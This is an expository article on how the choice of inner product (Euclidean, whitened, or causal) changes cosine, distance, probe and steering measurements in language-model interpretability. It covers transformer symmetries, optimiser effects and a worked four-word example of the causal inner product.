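# The choice of inner product in interpretability tools for language models

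## Activations, inner products and whitening

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network is doing by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. In language models, researchers often treat these numbers as vectors in a space with many dimensions and measure angles, lengths and distances there. Every such measurement needs an inner product, which is a rule for combining two vectors into one number. Most tools use the ordinary dot product, usually without comment. Other inner products can give quite different results for the same model.

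### From activations to probabilities

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of d numbers for each token position. This vector is called the activation, written h. Its length d can range from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones.

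*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main pathway of a transformer as a residual stream, which is a running sum. Each layer reads from the current sum by multiplying it by a matrix, does its own computation, and adds the result back.

After the last layer the model turns the activation into probabilities. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector g, again d numbers long. The dot product

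gᵀh = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + g_d h_d

gives that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all tokens, so that the results add up to 1. With only two tokens and logits of 3 and 2, the probabilities are e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 73% and 27%. At this last step h affects the output only through those dot products.

### The linear representation hypothesis

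The idea behind most of these tools is older than transformers. In earlier word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", as if a single direction represented the change from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that high-level concepts such as gender, sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions in the space of activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the current use of the phrase to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic. They count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

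"Correspond" in that sentence has at least three meanings in use, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). It can mean that the differences between matched pairs ("woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king") all lie along one line. It can mean that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, predicts the concept, such as whether the output will be in French. It can also mean that adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone, which is the idea behind steering.

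Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out another ambiguity. A feature might be a single direction, or it might only behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks interpretability depends on addition and scaling, and could adapt fairly easily to features with two or more dimensions.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect include days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral in three other models. Results can also depend on how the researcher frames the concept. In a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces scored only 62–75%, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that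 the hypothesis is true or false only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, add that methods built on the hypothesis are often brittle and have usually performed worse than direct fine-tuning. One gap they identify is that these methods assume, without stating it, that the space is flat, or even Euclidean.

All of these versions can be stated without an inner product, because differences, weighted sums and additions don't require a notion of angle or length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers introduce an inner product when they report evidence such as a cosine, a norm or a share of variance.

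### Inner products and metrics

The dot product is one member of a large family. Take a d-by-d table of numbers M and define the inner product of u and v as

uᵀMv.

In two dimensions, if M has a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two entries, uᵀMv equals a·u₁v₁ + b·(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁) + c·u₂v₂. M, called the metric, has to be symmetric, so that the order of u and v makes no difference. It also has to be positive definite, meaning uᵀMu is above zero for every u except the zero vector. When a = c = 1 and b = 0, M is the identity matrix I and the inner product is the dot product, which is the Euclidean case.

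Once M is fixed, the rest of the geometry follows:

- The length of u is √(uᵀMu).
- The cosine between u and v is uᵀMv divided by the product of their lengths. When it is zero, u and v are orthogonal.
- The projection of u onto v, the part of u that lies along v, is (vᵀMu / vᵀMv) v.
- The distance between u and v is the length of u − v, and the nearest neighbour of u is whichever point makes that distance smallest.

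Multiplying M by 4 doubles every length but leaves all cosines, projections and neighbour rankings unchanged. However, if two vectors do not lie on the same line, we can give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 by choosing a suitable M. A cosine presented without a reason for the choice of M is therefore weak evidence about how two concepts relate.

This matters most for cosines of zero, because people tend to read orthogonal directions as independent concepts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which studies how chat models decline requests. Intervening on one refusal direction changed how the activations aligned with an orthogonal one, and vice versa. They concluded that orthogonality does not guarantee independence, and proposed a stricter test based on what happens to one direction when the other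 is removed.

M can be computed from the spread of the activations or from the unembedding vectors. The usual estimate of the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, uses the unembedding vectors. M can also be the Fisher metric, which measures how far a small change in the activation moves the output distribution. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that the Euclidean product misses part of the geometry of learned features, and they compare two features by dᵢᵀSdⱼ, with S derived from the model's activations. However, they measure how well the features reconstruct an activation by ordinary squared error, which corresponds to M = I.

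### Covariance, whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Getting a metric from data starts with the covariance matrix Σ of many activations. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, meaning its average squared deviation from its mean. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two coordinates, meaning the average product of their deviations, which is positive when they tend to be high together.

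Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, z = Wh, that makes the covariance matrix of z the identity, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, treat it as a generalisation of standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation but doesn't remove the correlations. People often subtract the mean as well, but this doesn't change the variances or covariances.

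Whitening the data and setting M to the inverse covariance are the same act, and the proof takes three lines. The covariance of Wh is WΣWᵀ, so whitening requires WΣWᵀ = I. Rearranging gives WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The dot product of two whitened vectors is then

(Wu)ᵀ(Wv) = uᵀWᵀWv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The Euclidean inner product of whitened activations equals the inner product of the original activations with M = Σ⁻¹. Infinitely many matrices W whiten the data, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Kessy and colleagues compare five popular ones. The choice of W doesn't affect angles or distances, because the rotation cancels in WᵀW. It matters only for methods that analyze coordinates one at a time.

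Setting M = Σ⁻¹ gives the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures how far apart two points are relative to how much the data vary in the direction between them. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1, so standardising them changes nothing, and their covariance is 0.8. The inverse covariance matrix then has about 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the origin by Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16, because the data vary much more along the line from the origin through (1, 1) than across it.

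*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this inner product to compare a direction for reasoning with a direction for safety at each layer of a model. The whitened cosine starts at +0.47 in the lowest layer, crosses zero around layer 10 and reaches −0.23 at layer 30. The covariance Σ for each layer is estimated from 600 activations, half from harmful requests and half from ordinary instructions. If the activations have more than 600 dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so the method adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry to make it invertible. The sign change therefore depends on the 600 prompts and the added constant as well as on the two directions.

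### Vectors to add and vectors to read with

Interpretability tools use two kinds of vector that software stores in the same form, as d numbers. Researchers add a steering vector v to an activation h, giving h + v. They use a readout vector w to score activations, giving wᵀh. Probe weights and unembedding vectors are readout vectors.

They part ways as soon as the coordinates change. Suppose someone re-describes every activation with an invertible matrix A, so that h becomes Ah. Then h + v becomes Ah + Av, and the vector to add is now Av. A readout vector has to go on giving the same scores, which forces it to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w):

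(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh.

If A doubles every activation, steering vectors double and readout vectors halve.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, only one rule for turning a readout vector into one that can be added to an activation works in every coordinate system, and it is useless because it sends everything to zero. An inner product makes the conversion possible. Given its matrix M, the vector v yields the readout vector Mv, and the readout vector w yields the vector M⁻¹w. For these conversions to stay consistent when a change of coordinates sends v to Av, M must become A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹.

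When M = I, the conversion leaves all d numbers unchanged, so it is easy to perform without noticing. The standard example is adding a probe's weights to an activation. Park and colleagues (2026) call this a "type mismatch" that is valid only when the geometry is Euclidean. The practice is still common. For example, Yao and colleagues cite a study that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to activations, and compares the two by cosine similarity.

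The distinction also shows how to whiten a probe, which is easy to get backwards. If whitening maps an activation h to Wh, it maps a probe w to W⁻ᵀw. The dot product of two whitened probes is then w₁ᵀΣw₂, which uses the covariance Σ rather than its inverse. Dividing this by the lengths of the whitened probes gives the correlation between the probes' scores across the data.

### Stretching one axis

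In a two-dimensional example, there are three activations, p, q and r, and a vocabulary of two tokens with unembedding vectors g and k. The transformation A stretches the first axis by a factor of 3. It multiplies the first coordinate of each activation by 3 and divides the first coordinate of each unembedding vector by 3, because unembedding vectors are readout vectors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
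| p | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| q | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| r | (2.5, 1) | (7.5, 1) |
| g | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2) |
| k | (2, 0) | (2/3, 0) |
| Logits at p | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Logits at q | −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 |
| Logits at r | 4.5 and 5 | 4.5 and 5 |
| Cosine of p and q | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cosine of g and k | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Distance from p to q | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from p to r | 1.5 | 4.5 |

All the logits, and therefore all the probabilities, are unchanged. But the angle between p and q has shrunk from 90 to about 37 degrees, and the nearest neighbour of p is now q instead of r. The two unembedding vectors have moved apart.

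If we steer by adding g to an activation, we add (1, 2) in the original coordinates. In the stretched coordinates we add (1/3, 2), which is equivalent to adding (1/9, 2) in the original ones, so the same method produces two different interventions on functionally the same model.

Transforming M along with the coordinates restores the original angles. In the stretched coordinates, the original metric has 1/9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the inner product of p and q is 9/9 − 1 = 0, as before. A metric computed from data adjusts automatically, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and cosines under its inverse stay the same. However, these cosines depend on the data used to compute Σ.

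Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, ran the same kind of test on trained image classifiers, transforming the hidden activations and compensating in the final linear layer so that predictions stayed identical. The cosine between two activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a small network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in a convolutional network for photographs. In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had an overlap score of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list), which is equivalent to replacing between one and two of the ten. Cain chose the transformations by hand, and the networks are tiny. Transformers also contain normalisation steps that rule out many such changes, so these figures don't show how far the angles in a language model could shift.

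### Where the tools need an inner product

Most interpretability tools mix steps that need an inner product with steps that do not.

| Tool | Needs no inner product | Needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (a readout vector fitted to predict a concept) | Scoring an activation | Penalising large weights during fitting; taking the cosine of two probes |
| Steering vector | Subtracting one average activation from another; adding the result | Measuring the size of the push; turning a probe into a push |
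| Erasure and ablation (removing a concept from the activation) | Naming the direction to remove | Orthogonal projection, which decides how much of the activation lies along it |
| Patching (copying activations from one run into another) | Copying the whole activation | Copying only the part inside a subspace, by orthogonal projection |
| Similarity measures for layers and models | Canonical correlation, which matches up linear readouts | Cosines, nearest neighbours, and scores built from them |
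| Feature dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder | Writing an activation as a weighted sum of features | Squared reconstruction error; cosines between features |

Safety researchers rely on the right-hand column when they claim that two concepts are independent inside a model, that an edit to its activations is small, or that two models represent their inputs similarly. Each of these claims is relative to some M. Without a reason for choosing that M, the claim may reflect the coordinates that training happened to produce.

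## What the architecture fixes about the inner product

The stretched-axis example generalises to any layer that multiplies an activation by a matrix. If the next layer computes Wh, replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the network's outputs the same for any invertible matrix D. But the dot product of two activations u and v becomes uᵀDᵀDv, which is the inner product with M = DᵀD. Every inner product has this form for some D. If all these versions of the network are equally good, there is no more reason to use the Euclidean cosine than the cosine defined by any other inner product.

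How much the cosines change depends on D. Cain varied the condition number of D on the photograph network described earlier. The condition number is the largest factor by which D stretches any direction divided by the smallest. At a condition number of 1, D is a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a uniform rescaling, and the cosines don't change. At 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, the overlap score fell to 0.63, and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. Whitening can require a condition number higher than 20. The variances in the digit network ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening its activations takes a D with a condition number of about 49.

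Most activations in a transformer pass through something non-linear before the next matrix, unlike the activations in Cain's networks. This limits which D the rest of the network can undo, and the limits differ from one part of the model to another.

### Outputs, attention heads and neurons

The last step of a language model is the closest match to Cain's experiments, because the unembedding vectors can compensate for any invertible map A of the final activation. Park, Choe and Veitch's case for a causal inner product starts from this freedom. A standard transformer can't store every such A in its weights, because the final activation comes out of a normalisation step whose usual parameters are gains (one learned multiplier per coordinate). But the gains are enough to make cosines arbitrary. For example, tripling the first gain produces the stretch in the earlier example, as long as the unembedding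 vectors compensate. This doesn't work in a model that uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding vectors, because changing one changes the other.

Attention layers have more freedom. They move information between token positions using several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the activation at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and the activation at each position so far by W_K to get a key k. The dot product qᵀk determines how much weight the head gives that position. For any invertible Λ,

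(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk,

so each head's queries and keys can change coordinates freely as long as they do so in opposite ways. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product on queries survives this. If Λ doubles every query, the inner product of any two queries quadruples, while the model computes the same function. Cosines do survive doubling, but they don't survive a Λ that stretches one axis.

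Many current models also use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Λ must then commute with those rotations. It can still rotate and scale each pair separately, which leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384 for a head with 128 dimensions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that queries and keys have no other freedom, apart from reordering the heads. Scaling the pairs by different factors still changes lengths and cosines, so the architecture does not single out the dot product.

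Some newer models restrict the maps further. According to *SwiftQK* (2026), recent open model series normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product. *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that a map can pass through this normalisation step only if it is a rotation or reflection that commutes with the step's gains. However, the gains can change too. Doubling the query gains for one rotary pair and halving its key gains leaves every attention score the same but changes the cosines between keys.

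This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using cosine similarity between stored keys to decide which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that two versions of the same model can end up discarding different tokens. They propose measuring the squared distance between two keys as

(k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that the model produces. This equals the average squared change in attention score from swapping one key for the other. It is the same in every version of the model, because the changes to the queries and keys cancel. They derive the formula but don't test whether it picks better tokens to discard.

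A head then uses its weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and an output matrix maps the result into the residual stream. Averaging is linear, so applying any invertible linear map to the values leaves the head's output unchanged if the output matrix applies the inverse. Rotary encoding doesn't act on the values, so it doesn't restrict the choice of map. Heads that share one set of values must also share the map, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes for rotations.

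Feed-forward layers allow far fewer changes of basis, because they apply a non-linear function to each of their hidden numbers, or neurons, separately. A rotation would mix the neurons before that function acts, and the next matrix could not unmix them. The neurons can always be reordered, and sometimes rescaled, without changing the layer's output. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the cases. ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights compensates. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, doesn't have this property. SwiGLU, which Llama-style models use, multiplies a non-linear branch by a linear one, and the linear branch can be rescaled.

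### The residual stream

Most probes and steering vectors act on the residual stream, where the limiting step is normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which rescales an activation x to a standard length and then applies the gains. Leaving the gains aside, RMSNorm(x) = √d·x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length. For a rotation or reflection R and a general invertible matrix A,

RMSNorm(Rx) = √d·Rx/‖Rx‖ = R·RMSNorm(x), because ‖Rx‖ = ‖x‖

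RMSNorm(Ax) = √d·Ax/‖Ax‖ = (‖x‖/‖Ax‖)·A·RMSNorm(x).

The next matrix can undo R but not the factor ‖x‖/‖Ax‖, which varies between activations. If A stretches the first axis by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the factor is 1/3 for an activation along that axis and 1 for an activation at right angles to it. The factor is constant only when A stretches every direction equally. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the result for rotations and includes the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

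The gains can be absorbed into W, because multiplying each coordinate by its gain and then applying W is the same as applying one matrix that combines the two. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, do this, and the remaining freedom is any rotation or reflection of the residual stream, plus one overall scale factor. The same rotation has to apply throughout the model, since every layer adds its output to the same running sum. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this on a small, randomly initialised transformer. A shared rotation left the predicted probabilities essentially unchanged. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them significantly, and giving each its own general linear map changed them much more.

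If researchers leave the gains in place, the only options are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves this for models in which no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation step, and finds no such pair in five public models. Random signed permutations of Llama-3.1-8B and several other models changed the logits by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed them by about 106. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling, so with its parameters left in place it allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. Researchers can absorb the subtraction into neighbouring matrices too, which makes rotations available again.

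| Where | Changes that preserve the function | Do Euclidean cosines stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Final activation and unembedding vectors | Any invertible map in principle; stretching along the axes in a standard model | No |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible map per head; with rotary encoding, rotating and scaling each pair | No |
| Values | Any invertible map per head or group of heads | No |
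| Feed-forward neurons | Reordering; also rescaling with ReLU or SwiGLU | With GELU only |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections with one overall scale; signed permutations if the gains stay explicit | Yes |

Cain's argument fails for the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer because the allowed changes of coordinates all have a condition number of 1, so they preserve cosines. Cosines can still change for a probe that reads the activation just after the gains are applied, because the gains can stretch the coordinates there.

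Among metrics fixed in advance, the dot product is the only one, up to scale, that respects the residual stream's symmetry under signed permutations. Suppose a fixed matrix M must give the same inner products after any signed permutation of the coordinates. Flipping the sign of coordinate i flips the sign of every off-diagonal entry in row i of M, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries, so these must be equal. M must therefore be a multiple of the identity. A metric computed from the model, such as the inverse covariance, doesn't have to take this form, because it transforms along with the model and so leaves the inner products unchanged.

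### Which measurements survive

Yao and colleagues turn this reasoning into an audit. For each common measurement, they ask for the largest group of transformations that leaves it unchanged. Their main entries are:

- **Any invertible linear map, plus a shift:** the exact rank of the centred activations, the span of a set of directions, whether one subspace contains another, and canonical correlation.
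- **Rotations and reflections with a uniform rescaling, plus a shift:** cosines and orthogonality, angles between subspaces, the leading principal components, effective rank (a smoothed count of the dimensions in use), agreement between nearest-neighbour lists, and linear CKA, a similarity score for layers.
- **Rotations and reflections without rescaling, plus a shift:** lengths, distances, the size of a steering push, and the squared reconstruction error of a feature dictionary.

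A measurement describes the model's function, rather than one way of writing it down, only if it stays the same under every change of coordinates that the architecture allows at that point. For queries and keys without rotary encoding, only the measurements in the first group meet this condition. In the residual stream, cosines meet it too. Lengths there depend on the overall scale, which the architecture leaves free, but dividing the length of a push by the length of the activation removes this dependence.

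The most restrictive step in an analysis usually determines which transformations leave the result intact. A difference in means holds up under any invertible linear map, but comparing it with another direction by cosine depends on angles, and giving it a particular length depends on scale. Lists of individual coordinates can change even when angles and lengths do not. When Sweeney applied a signed permutation to a model and its steering vectors together, the effects of steering changed by less than 0.0001, but the lists of the vectors' ten largest coordinates before and after had no overlap.

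One objection to the audit is that training produces one particular set of weights, so their geometry is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from that geometry has to show that it is stable across training runs.

There is some indirect evidence of this for the residual stream. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned independently trained GPT-2 models by applying one rotation or reflection to the residual stream and matching neurons and heads. They could then interpolate between the models' weights with little or no rise in loss. Li and Shen got nearly the same result for language models with 160 million parameters. If separate runs stretched the residual stream in very different ways, a rotation would probably align them poorly. However, neither group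 compared the angles between concepts.

### How training refers to the dot product

Training also gives the Euclidean product a special role, partly through gradient descent. The gradient is a readout vector for the weights, since its dot product with a small change in the weights gives the change in the loss. Gradient descent adds a multiple of this vector to the weights, just as one might add a probe's weights to an activation. Both convert a readout vector into a change to what it reads, and this conversion assumes M = I. Two models that compute the same function can therefore learn differently.

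Kim works this out for queries and keys. Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c preserves the function but divides the gradient of W_Q by c and multiplies that of W_K by c. Relative to its size, the enlarged matrix moves c² times less in each step of gradient descent. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this can change which heads have the largest gradients, so a ranking of heads by gradient also depends on which version of the model is used. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides out the scale of the gradients, but it does not keep the two versions equivalent because it makes the same numerical update to both. To stay equivalent, the rescaled version would need an update c times larger for W_Q and c times smaller for W_K.

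The effect can be large. In a model with 124 million parameters, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices partway through training, which barely changed the loss at that moment. By the end of training, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 higher than that of an unmodified copy. Rebalancing the pairs brought it to within 0.02 of the copy's.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, also penalises some equivalent versions of the weights more than others. For a pair of matrices A and B, the penalty on cA and B/c is c²‖A‖² + ‖B‖²/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) describes weight decay as pushing the optimiser towards one representative of each family of equivalent query and key weights. Rotations don't change the penalty, so weight decay favours a particular scale and shape but no particular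 axes. The same is true of initialisation when every weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

Adam has preferred axes because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo treat rotated copies of a model alike, while Adam does so only when the rotation is a signed permutation of the axes. Singh tested this with pairs of transformers that computed the same function but differed by a rotation of their queries and keys. The two models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%.

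The optimiser argument for the Euclidean product is therefore weaker for Adam than for plain gradient descent. Several papers that Singh cites describe Adam as taking the steepest step when the size of a step is its largest entry. That measure doesn't come from any inner product. It depends on the choice of coordinate axes and doesn't define angles.

### Privileged coordinates

Adam treats the coordinate axes specially, and this seems to affect activations. In large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This surprised interpretability researchers, because nothing obvious in a model that treats all rotations alike would single out the coordinate axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer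 had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes didn't remove the extreme values. Rotating all the weights of the resulting model barely changed its loss, so the finished model didn't depend on those particular axes.

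Next, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from and write to it. It performed as well as the original, but the outliers now appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, and the residual stream had none. That left Adam as the main suspected cause, although they said they had not proved it.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories using either Adam or gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

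In larger models, Adam may not be the whole explanation. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained without extreme outliers by using both Muon and a single gain per normalisation step, and reports that Muon alone was not enough. *S2D* (2026) also found large outliers with both Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Separate gains for each coordinate also single out the coordinate axes, so it makes sense that removing them would help.

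These experiments show that the coordinates are not arbitrary, but this doesn't make the dot product a better measure of similarity. Outliers can distort it badly. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for 24% of the activation's squared length. Two activations that share this outlier and are otherwise orthogonal have a cosine of 0.24. Rotating the model doesn't help. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotations to remove outliers from the hidden state of trained models without changing the output, to make the models easier to compress. The rotation spreads the outlier over many coordinates, but the cosine is still 0.24.

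### Equal lengths and unequal effects

The best argument for the Euclidean product in the residual stream is that the model computes Euclidean lengths in RMSNorm. If a steering push doubles the length of an activation, RMSNorm halves the original activation's contribution to its output, whatever the direction of the push. This is a good reason to report the size of a push relative to the activation. But relative size doesn't measure how strongly the next layers respond to the push, which depends on their weights.

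Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, tested whether equal Euclidean errors have equal effects on a model's output. An earlier pruning method, SliceGPT, makes a model smaller by deleting the residual stream directions whose removal causes the smallest squared Euclidean error in the activations. Rotating the model doesn't change this error, so it is well defined. But when Thrash et al. held the size of the error fixed in Llama 3.2 3B and varied only its direction, the effect on the output varied. An estimate of the output's sensitivity to each direction generally predicted which errors would do more damage.

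Using this estimate together with the size of the activations gave better pruned models than SliceGPT. With 30% of the dimensions removed from Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity was 30, compared with 57 for SliceGPT and 12 for the full model. The divergence between the pruned and original models' predictions fell from 1.58 to 0.94. The improvement was much smaller for Mistral 7B, where the divergence fell from 0.98 to 0.91.

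The sensitivity estimate is a matrix that rotates with the model, so it respects the symmetries of the residual stream just as the dot product does. The architecture can rule out a measurement that changes when the model's function stays the same, but the choice between the dot product, the inverse covariance and a metric based on the output depends on what the measurement is for.

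## The causal inner product

An inner product can make the angle between two concept directions show whether the concepts can change independently. A model can write about a king or a queen, in English or in French, so the directions for gender and language should be orthogonal. Park and colleagues (2023) designed an inner product to meet this requirement. It applies to the last step of the model, where the model uses the unembedding vectors g to score the final activation h.

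### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, these include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-versus-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable because the output can't be French and Russian at once.

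A concept can then have two representations. The unembedding representation is the direction shared by differences such as g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man), provided these are parallel. It is a readout vector because, if the next token is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are hᵀ(g(queen) − g(king)). A direction computed from word pairs avoids a problem with probes trained on text, which might also learn correlations. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe could use language to predict gender.

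The embedding representation is a steering vector, the direction from the activation for "He is the monarch of England" to the one for "She is the monarch of England", assuming that the two contexts differ only in what they imply about gender. Adding it should raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and leave that of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. Contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so it would be useful to compute this steering vector from the word pairs instead.

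### From a readout vector to a steering vector

Let w be the unembedding representation of gender, z that of any concept separable from gender, and v the steering vector we want. It has to satisfy

vᵀw > 0 and vᵀz = 0 for every such z.

Suppose that there are d − 1 of these other concepts and that their directions, together with w, span the d-dimensional space. The equations vᵀz = 0 then restrict v to a line, and vᵀw > 0 determines which way it points.

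A causal inner product is any inner product for which wᵀMz = 0 whenever the concepts represented by w and z are separable. Given such an M, the vector v = Mw satisfies both conditions, since vᵀw = wᵀMw is positive because M is positive definite, and vᵀz = wᵀMz = 0. Mw is therefore the steering vector, up to its length. This is the paper's central theorem. When M = I, steering means adding w itself, which is correct only if separable concepts are already orthogonal under the dot product.

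M here measures unembedding vectors. The matching inner product for activations uses M⁻¹.

### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

In principle, we could find M by collecting thousands of concepts and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible. They instead assume that if v₁ and v₂ are the steering vectors of two separable concepts, the scores v₁ᵀg and v₂ᵀg are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, if we draw a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is about the list of tokens, so it could hold even if French words referred to men more often in running text.

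Write Cov(g) for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Since v₁ = Mw₁ and v₂ = Mw₂, the assumption says that

0 = v₁ᵀ Cov(g) v₂ = w₁ᵀ M Cov(g) M w₂.

If M = Cov(g)⁻¹, the product M Cov(g) M simplifies to M, and the equation becomes w₁ᵀMw₂ = 0, which is the definition of a causal inner product.

Other matrices also work. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and making d concepts mutually orthogonal fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues put the remaining d degrees of freedom (4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B) in a diagonal matrix D, which sets the lengths of the concepts relative to each other. They choose D = I, which gives M = Cov(g)⁻¹, and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

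However, there is a reason to use the inverse covariance that doesn't depend on the causal assumption. Adding v to the activation changes each token's logit by vᵀg, and the variance of these changes across the vocabulary is vᵀCov(g)v. Among all vectors that raise the logit of "queen" relative to that of "king" by a given amount, the one proportional to Cov(g)⁻¹(g(queen) − g(king)) minimizes this variance. But the variance counts every token equally, however unlikely the model is to produce it.

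### Four words in two dimensions

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, placed as in the table. The gender direction is (1, 0), from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine". The language direction is (1, 1), from "king" to "roi" and from "queen" to "reine". The Euclidean cosine between the two directions is 0.71.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit change from adding (4, −4) | Logit change from adding (4, 0) |
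|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +4 | +4 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 0 | +4 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +4 | +8 |

The covariance matrix of the four vectors is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. Multiplying the gender direction by the inverse gives (4, −4), whose dot product with the language direction is 4 − 4 = 0. Gender and language are therefore orthogonal under the causal inner product.

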